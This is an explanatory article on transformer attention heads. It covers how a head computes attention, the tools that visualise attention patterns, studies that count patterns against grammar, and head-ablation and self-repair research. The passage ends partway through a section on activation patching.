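# Attention-Head Visualisation and the Linear Decomposition of Attention Heads in Transformers

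## What an attention head computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Small units called attention heads carry information from one vector to another. For each word, a head computes a set of weights over the words it can draw on, then adds up transformed information from those words in proportion to the weights. A mid-sized model has a few hundred heads, and the largest models have thousands.

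Attention weights link pairs of words and lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to draw as lines of varying thickness or as a shaded grid. Attention-head visualisation means drawing these weights and interpreting the picture. Linear decomposition splits the matrices a head has learned in training into simpler parts, which show what the head responds to and what it passes on. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

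Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and mentioned interpretability as a possible "side benefit" of attention. They looked at the attention weights in their own models and reported that individual heads clearly performed different tasks, many of them apparently related to the syntax or meaning of the sentence. Judging whether this interpretation is justified requires knowing what the weights are and what else a head does.

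### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The model stores an embedding for each entry, which is a learned vector of *d* numbers; *d* was 512 in the original transformer and is far larger in recent models. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. To represent word order, the simplest models add a second vector that depends only on the token's position, while others build position into the attention computation.

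A fixed vector for each token is not enough to represent a text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so a useful representation of "it" has to include information from other words in the sentence.

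A transformer has a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer, which has several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward network, usually called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream, and the name has stuck. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the update for one layer in what is now the usual form. Setting aside normalisation, the stream at position *i* after layer ℓ is

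$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head *h* at that position, *H* is the number of heads in the layer and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that the final vector is the original embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP has added along the way. The model multiplies this final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a number for each entry in the vocabulary, the logit. A softmax (a function explained below) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

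Two properties of the residual stream matter when interpreting a head. First, information added to the stream stays there until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 3 wrote. Second, the vector at a position soon no longer represents only that position's token. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream is often reserved for information about other tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin note that near the top of the stack the stream usually represents the next token. A middle-layer head that attends to "road" therefore reads whatever has accumulated at that position, which may include a lot of information about the chicken.

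### Queries, keys, values and weights

Each head has four weight matrices, all fixed once training ends. Three of them turn the vector at a position into shorter vectors. With vectors written as rows, these are

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the attending position, called the query position. The key $k_j$ belongs to a position it may attend to, called a key position. Every position has a query, a key and a value $v_j$, which is the information it contributes when another position attends to it. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and each head's queries, keys and values had 64, so each head worked with a small part of what the stream contained.

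To decide how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of query and key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products) and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This number is the attention score, which is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The division keeps scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of the query and key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. For 64 dimensions, its typical size would be 8. Scores of that size would push the next step towards giving nearly all the weight to a single position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall because the gradients would be too small. Dividing by 8 brings the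 typical size back to 1.

The softmax then converts the scores of one query position into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The softmax outputs, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1. A head's attention pattern on one input is the table of all these weights, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Some works, including some on visualisation, use "score" for the number after the softmax, but here it means the number before. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. If one score in a row is 2 higher than another, its weight is about 7.4 times as large.

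The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to *i*. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so before the softmax the head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. GPT-2 and the other models in OpenAI's GPT series use this causal mask, but BERT, a Google model examined in much of the early work on visualisation, does not. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so every position may attend to every other. In BERT the sum therefore runs over the whole input, including the special markers at the start of the text and at the end of each segment.

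Finally the head adds up the values according to the weights and multiplies the result by its fourth matrix, which brings it back to the width of the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_i = r_i W_O$$

The vector $a_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at the query position. For all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the steps up to the output matrix collapse into the formula by which Vaswani and colleagues defined attention:

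$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The query and key matrices affect only the attention pattern, and they act through a single product, the QK matrix. The value and output matrices also act through a single product, the OV matrix. The softmax is the only step that is not multiplication and addition. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and every linear method of decomposing heads relies on this.

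### A head worked by hand

A head small enough to calculate on paper makes the steps concrete. Take a text of three tokens and a residual stream of two dimensions, with the vectors

$$x_1 = (3,0), \qquad x_2 = (0,1), \qquad x_3 = (1,0)$$

The head dimension is 1, so each query, key and value is a single number and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes nothing. The query weights are (1, 0), so the query is the first coordinate of a token's vector. The key weights are (0, 2), so the key is twice the second coordinate. The value weights are (1, 0), so the value is also the first coordinate. The head writes its output along the direction (0, 1).

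When the third token is the query position, its query is 1. The keys of the three tokens are 0, 2 and 0, so the scores are 0, 2 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. The values are 3, 0 and 1, so the weighted sum is 0.107 × 3 + 0.787 × 0 + 0.107 × 1, or about 0.43. The head adds the vector (0, 0.43) to the residual stream at the third position, which changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.43).

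The same calculation for the other two positions, with the causal mask in place, completes the attention pattern.

| Query position | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (masked) | 0 (masked) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (masked) | (0, 1.5) |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | (0, 0.43) |

The first row would be the same for any head in any causal model, because the first token can attend only to itself. The second row is evenly split because the second token's query is 0, which makes every score 0 whatever the keys are, so the softmax spreads the weight equally. Without the causal mask, as in BERT, the first token would have scores of 0, 6 and 0 and would place more than 99% of its weight on the second token. The vector written at the first token's position would then shrink from (0, 3) to about (0, 0.01).

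In the third row, most of the attention weight falls on a token whose value is 0. The pattern alone doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on the value weights.

### Why heads can be studied one at a time

A layer usually contains many heads, each with its own matrices and so its own attention pattern. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer because a single head averages everything it attends to into one result, whereas several heads can pick up different kinds of information from different places. Each head had only an eighth of the 512 dimensions, so the eight together took about as much computation as one full-width head.

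Their description of how the heads combine, however, makes them look inseparable. The layer places the results $r_i$ of all its heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies this by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the arrangement is equivalent to something simpler. Cut the large matrix into horizontal blocks, one for each head, with as many rows as that head's result has entries. By the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication, the first head's result only ever meets the first block, the second head's result only the second block, and so on, so that

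$$\left(r_i^1,\, r_i^2,\, \dots,\, r_i^H\right) W_O = r_i^1 W_O^1 + r_i^2 W_O^2 + \dots + r_i^H W_O^H$$

Each term on the right is the output of one head and also appears in the formula for the residual stream. To check this with the example above, suppose that a second head in the same layer has a result of 2 for the third token and writes along (1, 1). Joining the two heads' results end to end gives (0.43, 2). Multiplying this by the output matrix, whose rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1), gives (2, 2.43). Calculated separately, the heads write (0, 0.43) and (2, 2), which add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the joined version because graphics processors handle one large multiplication faster than several small ones, but each head's output can be calculated without the others.

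*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, writes the output of an attention layer as a double sum over heads and tokens. Each term is one token's vector multiplied by one head's value and output weights and scaled by one attention weight. The layer's output at a position can therefore be separated into contributions, each from a known head and source token.

Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs, but heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that includes those outputs. One can therefore state exactly what a head writes without examining the other heads in its layer, but not how its output will affect the rest of the model.

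Normalisation is a further complication. Transformers rescale their vectors by subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned gain and offset. In the most common design today, this happens only to the copy that an attention layer or MLP reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. The original design by Vaswani and colleagues instead normalises the running total after each addition, and Devlin and colleagues describe BERT as almost identical to it. In such models the heads of one layer still add up exactly, but later layers rescale the sum. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a scaling factor that varies from one vector to the next. This is a reasonable simplification for most purposes.

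### The number of patterns

Each head has its own matrices, so it produces its own pattern, and a new one for each input. Devlin and colleagues' BERT-Large, a small model by present standards, has 24 layers of 16 heads. It therefore produces 384 patterns for a single input, as Vig (2019) points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each pattern has 400 entries, for a total of about 150,000 attention weights.

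Nobody can look through that many numbers unaided, so one question is which regularities appear in the patterns, how often, and whether they reflect anything the model relies on. The other is what one needs besides the pattern to know what a head does. A pattern records where a head attends on one input, but not what made the query and key match, what information the head moved, or how that information affected the prediction.

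## What the visualisation tools display

Every tool that draws attention weights must omit most of them. The earliest tools show only a single sentence. More recent ones collect examples of one head's behaviour from thousands of texts, or trace what attention contributes to the model's prediction.

### One sentence at a time

The simplest question about a head is where it attends in a given sentence. In 2017 Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote a tool to display this as part of Tensor2Tensor, Google's software library for training neural networks. It shows the sentence in each of two columns and draws lines from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. The user can select several heads in one layer and overlay their patterns.

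Google Research's August 2017 blog post *Transformer* presented a picture of this kind as giving some insight into how the network reached a decision. The example was a pair of sentences much like those about the chicken, but with an animal and a street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so translating "it" requires deciding which noun it refers to. The model translated both sentences correctly, and in the layer shown, the weights from "it" shifted between the two nouns accordingly. The pictures don't show whether the translation depended on those weights, since other heads and layers also carry information to "it".

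Jesse Vig's BertViz (2019) adapts Jones's display to BERT and GPT-2 and adds two further views. In the head view, which is closest to Jones's display, the user can show only the lines for one token or, in BERT, only those from one input sentence to another. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* describes some heads with purely positional patterns. One GPT-2 head always attends to the previous word, and another spreads its weight about evenly over all earlier words except the first. Other heads link subjects with verbs or opening brackets with closing ones.

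To illustrate gender bias, Vig had GPT-2 continue the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". The continuation after "She" implied that the nurse was speaking, and the one after "He" implied that it was the doctor. Vig then found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". The prompts differ only in the pronoun, so word order cannot explain the difference, and the head could plausibly contribute to the bias. But it is one of 144 heads in this version of GPT-2, and Vig did not disable it to see whether the continuations changed, claiming only to have identified a potential source of bias.

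The model view helps a user decide which head to open. It shows the attention patterns of all heads on one input as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, in which BERT judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect the two sentences have cross-hatched thumbnails, which are easy to spot. A head that responds only to particular words is much easier to miss, because its thumbnail looks unremarkable for most sentences.

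The neuron view shows how the model computes an attention weight. "Neuron" here means a single entry of a query or key vector. When the user picks a token, the view displays columns for the token's query, the keys of the other tokens, the elementwise products of the query and each key, the sum of these products, and the softmax. The elementwise products show which entries account for a large score.

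Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades steadily with distance. The queries were nearly identical for all tokens except the first, so the words seemed to matter little. A few entries also stood out because their products shrank as the distance grew. If all tokens have the same query, a key gets the same score whichever token attends to it, so the head favours recent tokens only if scores rise along the text, which is consistent with the shrinking products. When scores rise by equal steps, the softmax cuts the weight by a constant factor for each token further back. Vig suggested that changing those few entries could lengthen or shorten the head's reach, but he did not try it.

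None of BertViz's three views shows the value vectors, which Vig left for future work, so the tool would not show the zero value in the head we worked through by hand above.

### Searching and mapping a corpus

Because a pattern in one sentence may be specific to that sentence, *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) combines an attention display with a search over a reference text whose words carry grammatical labels. The user selects a token, and the tool retrieves the 50 most similar tokens from the reference text and summarises their labels in histograms. It measures similarity by comparing either the tokens' vectors after a given layer or the results of chosen heads. A head's result is its weighted sum of values, so a search by head reflects the values as well as the attention weights.

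Hoover and colleagues used *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference text and hid the word "escape" from BERT in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city." After an early layer, the vector at the hidden position resembled those of punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". It clearly resembled those of verbs only from layer 6 onward. However, a search by the heads of layer 5 already returned mostly verbs. In 18 of the 50 matches, the word that received the most attention was the verb's direct object, as "din" is the object of "escape".

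The heads behind this last pattern were harder to find. Heads 6 and 9 together recovered the direct objects, with some determiners mixed in, but no single head did. A search using the six heads with the most weight on "din", the obvious candidates, mostly returned objects of prepositions, so choosing heads by the thickness of their lines in this one sentence would have given the wrong set.

Another head attended to the following word in all 50 matches. When Hoover and colleagues searched from "of" in "of her city", they found mainly prepositions followed by possessives such as "his", and concluded that the head had learned to detect that combination. A simpler explanation is that the head always copies from the next word, so its results are similar wherever the next word is similar to "her".

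exBERT still starts from a sentence that the user supplies. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, instead put the queries and keys of many sentences on one map. For each head they took the vectors from 200 sentences, about 10,000 in all, and reduced them from 64 dimensions to two or three. The map is meant to be read by distance: where a query lies close to a key, the attention between them should be high.

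Attention depends on dot products, though, and a large dot product does not guarantee a short distance. Yeh and colleagues improved the match with two adjustments that leave every attention weight as it was. They shifted all keys of a head by the same vector *u*, so that keys and queries have the same centre, and they multiplied the queries by a number *c* while dividing the keys by it:

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + u) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot u, \qquad (c\,q_i) \cdot (k_j / c) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

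The shift adds the same amount to all scores of a query position, which does not change the softmax output. In the hand-worked head, adding 5 to each key changes the third token's scores from 0, 2 and 0 to 5, 7 and 5, but its weights stay the same. The scaling does not change the scores. With both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Distance is therefore a good guide to the dot product in BERT and a rougher one in GPT-2.

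Viewing all 144 maps side by side reveals recurring shapes. In BERT, a spiral indicates a head that attends to the next token, and small clumps indicate an even stricter positional pattern. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. In GPT-2, many heads, especially in later layers, attend mostly to the first token, which surprised all the experts Yeh and colleagues consulted.

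The correlations are for the full vectors, so they do not measure what a two-dimensional map loses. Two of the available methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep close neighbours together and may distort everything else. One of the experts admired the spirals but asked how to know whether to trust them. Yeh and colleagues checked the spirals against the attention weights in individual sentences, and the same check would be sensible for any striking shape on such a map.

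### Tracing attention to the output

Another group of tools displays how attention contributes to a prediction. The LM Transparency Tool by Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) traces a prediction back through the layers and attributes changes in the residual stream to individual heads. *InTraVisTo* by Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) displays the whole model as a grid and as a flow diagram. The grid shows the vocabulary token most similar to the vector at each layer and position. In the flow diagram, the width of a band represents how much one component contributes to the next. The tool works backwards from the output, at each step dividing the flow between an attention layer and the residual stream according to the lengths of their vectors. It then divides the attention layer's share among source positions according to the attention weights, averaged over all heads.

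Brunello and colleagues' running example is an error by Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. Asked to reverse 13843234, it wrote 43234381, with the 8 and the last 3 in the wrong order. The grid showed an 8 for the MLP in the fourth-last layer at the step where 8 was the correct next digit. In the flow diagram, this MLP's share was 1.7%, against at least 1.8% for other components of that layer, and Brunello and colleagues read this as a correct signal that was slightly too weak. The difference is tiny, and vector length is a crude measure, since the next vector may cancel a long one.

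InTraVisTo also lets the user replace part of a vector and run the model again. When an 8 was inserted before the error, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This is an experiment, unlike a picture, but a weak one, because inserting the right answer would probably correct the digit whatever had caused the mistake.

### HeadVis

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis* at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and used it to study heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool again focuses on a single head, but draws on a broad sample of text.

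A session starts with a scatter plot in which every point is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the layer or one of several metrics. Heads at the extremes of a metric are often the interpretable ones. One metric, the induction score, helps find induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. The score is the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence. It counts only exact repetitions, so it can miss heads that match a word with its translation.

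Clicking on a head shows example texts, grouped by the largest attention weight the head reaches in them. The colour of each token represents the largest weight it places on any other token, and pressing a key switches the colouring to the largest weight it receives. Hovering over a token shows where it attends.

HeadVis also plots each head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The plots cover the token pairs for which the head writes its largest outputs. Separate clusters suggest that the head performs several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues use the plots to form hypotheses rather than to test them. Clusters may differ along directions that do not affect the attention scores, and behaviours may separate only in dimensions that the plot omits.

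The user can then select a pair of tokens and request an attribution. HeadVis splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent recognisable properties. It splits the head's output in the same way. The attribution can explain attention that the words alone don't explain, such as when a head attends to a line break because of the rhyme before it.

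The public release, Anthropic's *headvis* repository, is unmaintained and much less complete than the internal tool. It contains a working interface, but users have to write most of the code that computes the data and answers live requests. Attributions also require a set of features trained on the user's own model. Luger and colleagues left two functions out of the release, the option to enter custom text and the ranking of all heads by their weight on a chosen token pair. Users can rebuild the first because the repository specifies how a server should handle custom text.

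Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, hosts a ready-made version of *HeadVis*. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, that it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can find heads from a menu by induction score, by how much tokens attend to the previous token or to themselves, or by entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely.

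### How display choices change the picture

Averaging over heads makes a display readable but can show a pattern that no head has. Suppose one head places 0.9 of its weight on the previous token and another places 0.9 on the first token, with the remainder elsewhere. Their average is 0.45 on each, which looks like a single head that divides its attention between the two. *Attention of a Kiss* (Cole and Grierson, 2025) presents a tool for artists that draws how strongly each word of a prompt bears on each region of a generated video. The video model has 360 heads that relate words to regions, and the default view averages them all. The average for "cat" is concentrated on the cat. Viewed separately, some heads focus on the main object, others focus on the background, and many are almost blank.

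Thresholds have a similar effect. For images, AttentionViz can draw only weights above 0.1, because drawing all of them made the picture unreadable. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 positions, each gets a weight of 0.05 and no lines appear. If it spreads its attention evenly over eight, each gets 0.125 and all the lines appear. For text, AttentionViz draws only each token's two largest weights on its maps, which makes a head that spreads its attention evenly look selective.

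In many GPT-2 heads, the first token receives most of the attention. AttentionViz lets the user hide this token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. HeadVis skips the first position when selecting the largest weights. The table shows how such choices change the display for an invented head attending from the last word of "The doctor called her".

| Display | The | doctor | called | her |
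|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Weights above 0.1 | 0.90 | not drawn | not drawn | not drawn |
| Two largest weights | 0.90 | 0.06 | not drawn | not drawn |
| First token hidden, rest rescaled | hidden | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the head seems to link "her" firmly with "doctor", although only 6% of its attention goes there. The link may be real, and it is often visible only when the first token is hidden, but the thickness of the line then no longer shows how much of the head's attention goes to "doctor". Colour scales have the same problem if the darkest shade always marks the largest weight in the picture, because a head whose weights never exceed 0.1 then looks as strongly focused as one whose weights reach 0.9.

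The choice of text matters at least as much. Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour across a broad sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head, known from earlier work to track line width, also attended between the two halves of split words and years. A large sample doesn't remove the problem entirely. Most of the shapes in AttentionViz were stable across datasets, but one appeared only when BERT processed sentence pairs from a test of logical entailment. HeadVis also offers groups with lower weights, because a user who looks only at the group with the largest weights sees the head at its most extreme.

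### From a picture to a test

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still lists BertViz and exBERT among the methods for explaining language models. It distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. A picture of attention is faithful to the weights, provided the viewer knows what the display omits, but it may not be a faithful explanation of the output.

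There is little evidence on how well people draw conclusions from these tools. Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building AttentionViz and four experts afterwards, including two from the first round. The experts liked seeing all heads at once, though one worried that so many would overwhelm users. The papers on BertViz, exBERT and HeadVis rely on worked examples by the people who built the tools. None of the four papers measured whether viewers judge a head more accurately with the tool than without it.

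Inspection can establish a regularity definite enough to test. In a model that processes images, Yeh and colleagues noticed a head in which each image patch attended only to itself. That would happen if the head computed queries and keys in nearly the same way, so they compared its query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94. The pattern was therefore a property of the head's weights and not just of the images they had chosen.

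Even so, the comparison did not show whether the model needs that head. The maps also do not show whether GPT-2 needs the heads that attend mostly to the first token. Yeh and colleagues suggested that these heads may partly explain why other researchers could remove most of a transformer's heads with little loss in performance. The maps make this a reasonable guess, but testing it would require removing those heads and measuring how much worse the model performs.

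## Counting patterns over a corpus and removing heads

The simplest way to check a rule suggested by a picture of a head's attention is to count how often the head's pattern fits the rule across many sentences. A more demanding test is to remove the head. Researchers tried both in 2019, on BERT and on translation models that are tiny by today's standards, and studies of much larger models still follow their designs.

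### Counting matches with grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT as a ready-made classifier. For any word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the largest weight. They ran BERT on *Wall Street Journal* articles with grammatical labels and counted how often this prediction was the word the label pointed to.

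Such counts are easy to misread because grammatically related words in English tend to be close together. A head that always attends to the next word will often link "the" with its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared every head with a fixed offset, which always picks the word at a set distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed offset, % correct |
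|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Particles have the highest accuracy in the table, but this is among the less impressive results because the fixed offset already gets 91.4%. For nouns that modify nouns, there is no sign that the head does anything except attend to a neighbour. For determiners and objects, the heads beat the fixed offset by more than 40 points. Picking the best of 144 heads after seeing the results gives them some advantage, but hardly one that large.

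One head also did well at linking mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a small system of hand-written rules.

No single head handled all of grammar. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the attention weights of all heads with word vectors, and it found the right word 77% of the time. The information is therefore spread over many heads, although a trained classifier can pick up information that BERT itself never uses.

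Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted patterns by shape instead. They labelled about 400 pictures of attention patterns by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Their five types were:

- vertical stripes, where all tokens attend to the same few positions, mostly BERT's special markers
- diagonals, where tokens attend to their neighbours
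- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

Kovaleva and colleagues found that the share of heads with heterogeneous patterns ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task for which they had fine-tuned BERT (trained it further). They regard this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might track meaningful structure beyond adjacency and markers. Heads that track grammar can still fall outside this share, because a head that links verbs with subjects can look diagonal in English. Their search for such heads returned only candidates with diagonal patterns, and they could not tell whether these heads tracked grammar or just attended to neighbouring words. The fixed-offset comparison is meant to separate these two explanations.

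### Removing heads from a trained model

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, normally 1. They removed, or ablated, a head by setting its switch to 0, and did not retrain the model afterwards.

Michel and colleagues' main test case was an English–French translation model of the original transformer design. Its encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder generates the translation and also attends to the encoder's output. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, which rates overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. They removed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those improved it.

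In most layers, even removing all heads but one caused little loss. The exception was the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

It would be wrong to conclude that 88 of the 96 encoder heads do nothing. Michel and colleagues next removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those of least estimated importance. Their estimate was the average sensitivity of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on a text *x*) to the switch:

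$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value prevents texts where the head helps from cancelling out texts where it does harm. About 20% of the heads could be removed from the translation model, and 40% from a BERT model, before performance dropped sharply. Many heads that can be removed individually therefore cannot all be removed together.

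Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more by letting the model adapt. They started from a trained English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads, gave each head a gate $g_h$ that multiplies its output, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Gradient descent cannot minimise a plain count of open gates, because a count changes in jumps. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate a random number between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

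$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

A larger λ leaves fewer heads. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the closed heads. On a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, and BLEU fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they removed 44 heads, and BLEU fell by 0.25.

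Voita and colleagues also counted attention patterns before pruning heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation with accuracy at least 10% higher than always choosing the best fixed position. One head in the first layer tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence. After pruning to 17 heads, the subtitle model still had heads for all these functions, and Voita and colleagues concluded that the specialised heads account for most of the model's performance.

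The retraining complicates that conclusion. As Voita and colleagues removed heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, so the remaining heads no longer all did what they had done when first classified. Michel and colleagues' translation model, with a fifth of its encoder heads left and no retraining, scored around 30 BLEU, a loss of about 6. Voita and colleagues kept a similar fraction and lost 0.15 BLEU. The models and test sets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from retraining. Voita and colleagues' result shows how few heads a translation encoder can work with, which may be far fewer than the original encoder used.

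### Why a removal can mislead

Suppose two heads both copy the subject of a sentence to the verb, and later layers need only one copy. Removing both heads ruins the prediction, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time would conclude that both are useless.

Other components may also change their output when a head is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate for missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, over a million tokens. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the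 later layers, but it was seldom complete.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks the compensation down by source. It zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the difference between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the lost difference, of which 0.51 came from changes in the contributions of other heads and MLPs. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer, which suppressed it less, and from the final normalisation, which rescaled what was left.

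*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this is not repair, because the opposition between heads already exists in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the answer, and a later head subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a net contribution of 1. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. An observer may conclude that the model repaired half the damage, although the second head still follows the same rule. Whether or not this is repair, the drop in performance understates how much the removed head contributed directly.

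A search for backup heads therefore has to remove the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work on one sentence-completion task had identified three main heads and eight backups. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing them from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were gone raised this to 94%.

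Setting a head's output to zero can also cause damage unrelated to the information the head carries. Suppose a head always writes a number between 4.9 and 5.1 along some direction. Its information lies entirely in the small variation around 5, but later layers have only ever received values near 5, so an output of 0 puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of texts, which removes only the variation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two methods and found that with zeroing, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

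*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a head's output with the constant vector that gives the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so replacing the output with either makes the head look at least as important as this method does. The method measures what the head contributes beyond what any constant could supply. Other heads can still compensate under all of these replacements.

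### How many heads carry one behaviour

Recent studies of large models often use activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from a run on a slightly different input, rather than with a constant. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Counting Circuits* to study how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, counts objects. They made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots in otherwise matching layouts and patched one head at a time. Patching changed the logit difference for the answer by more than 0.05 for 43 of the model's 784 heads (5.5%).

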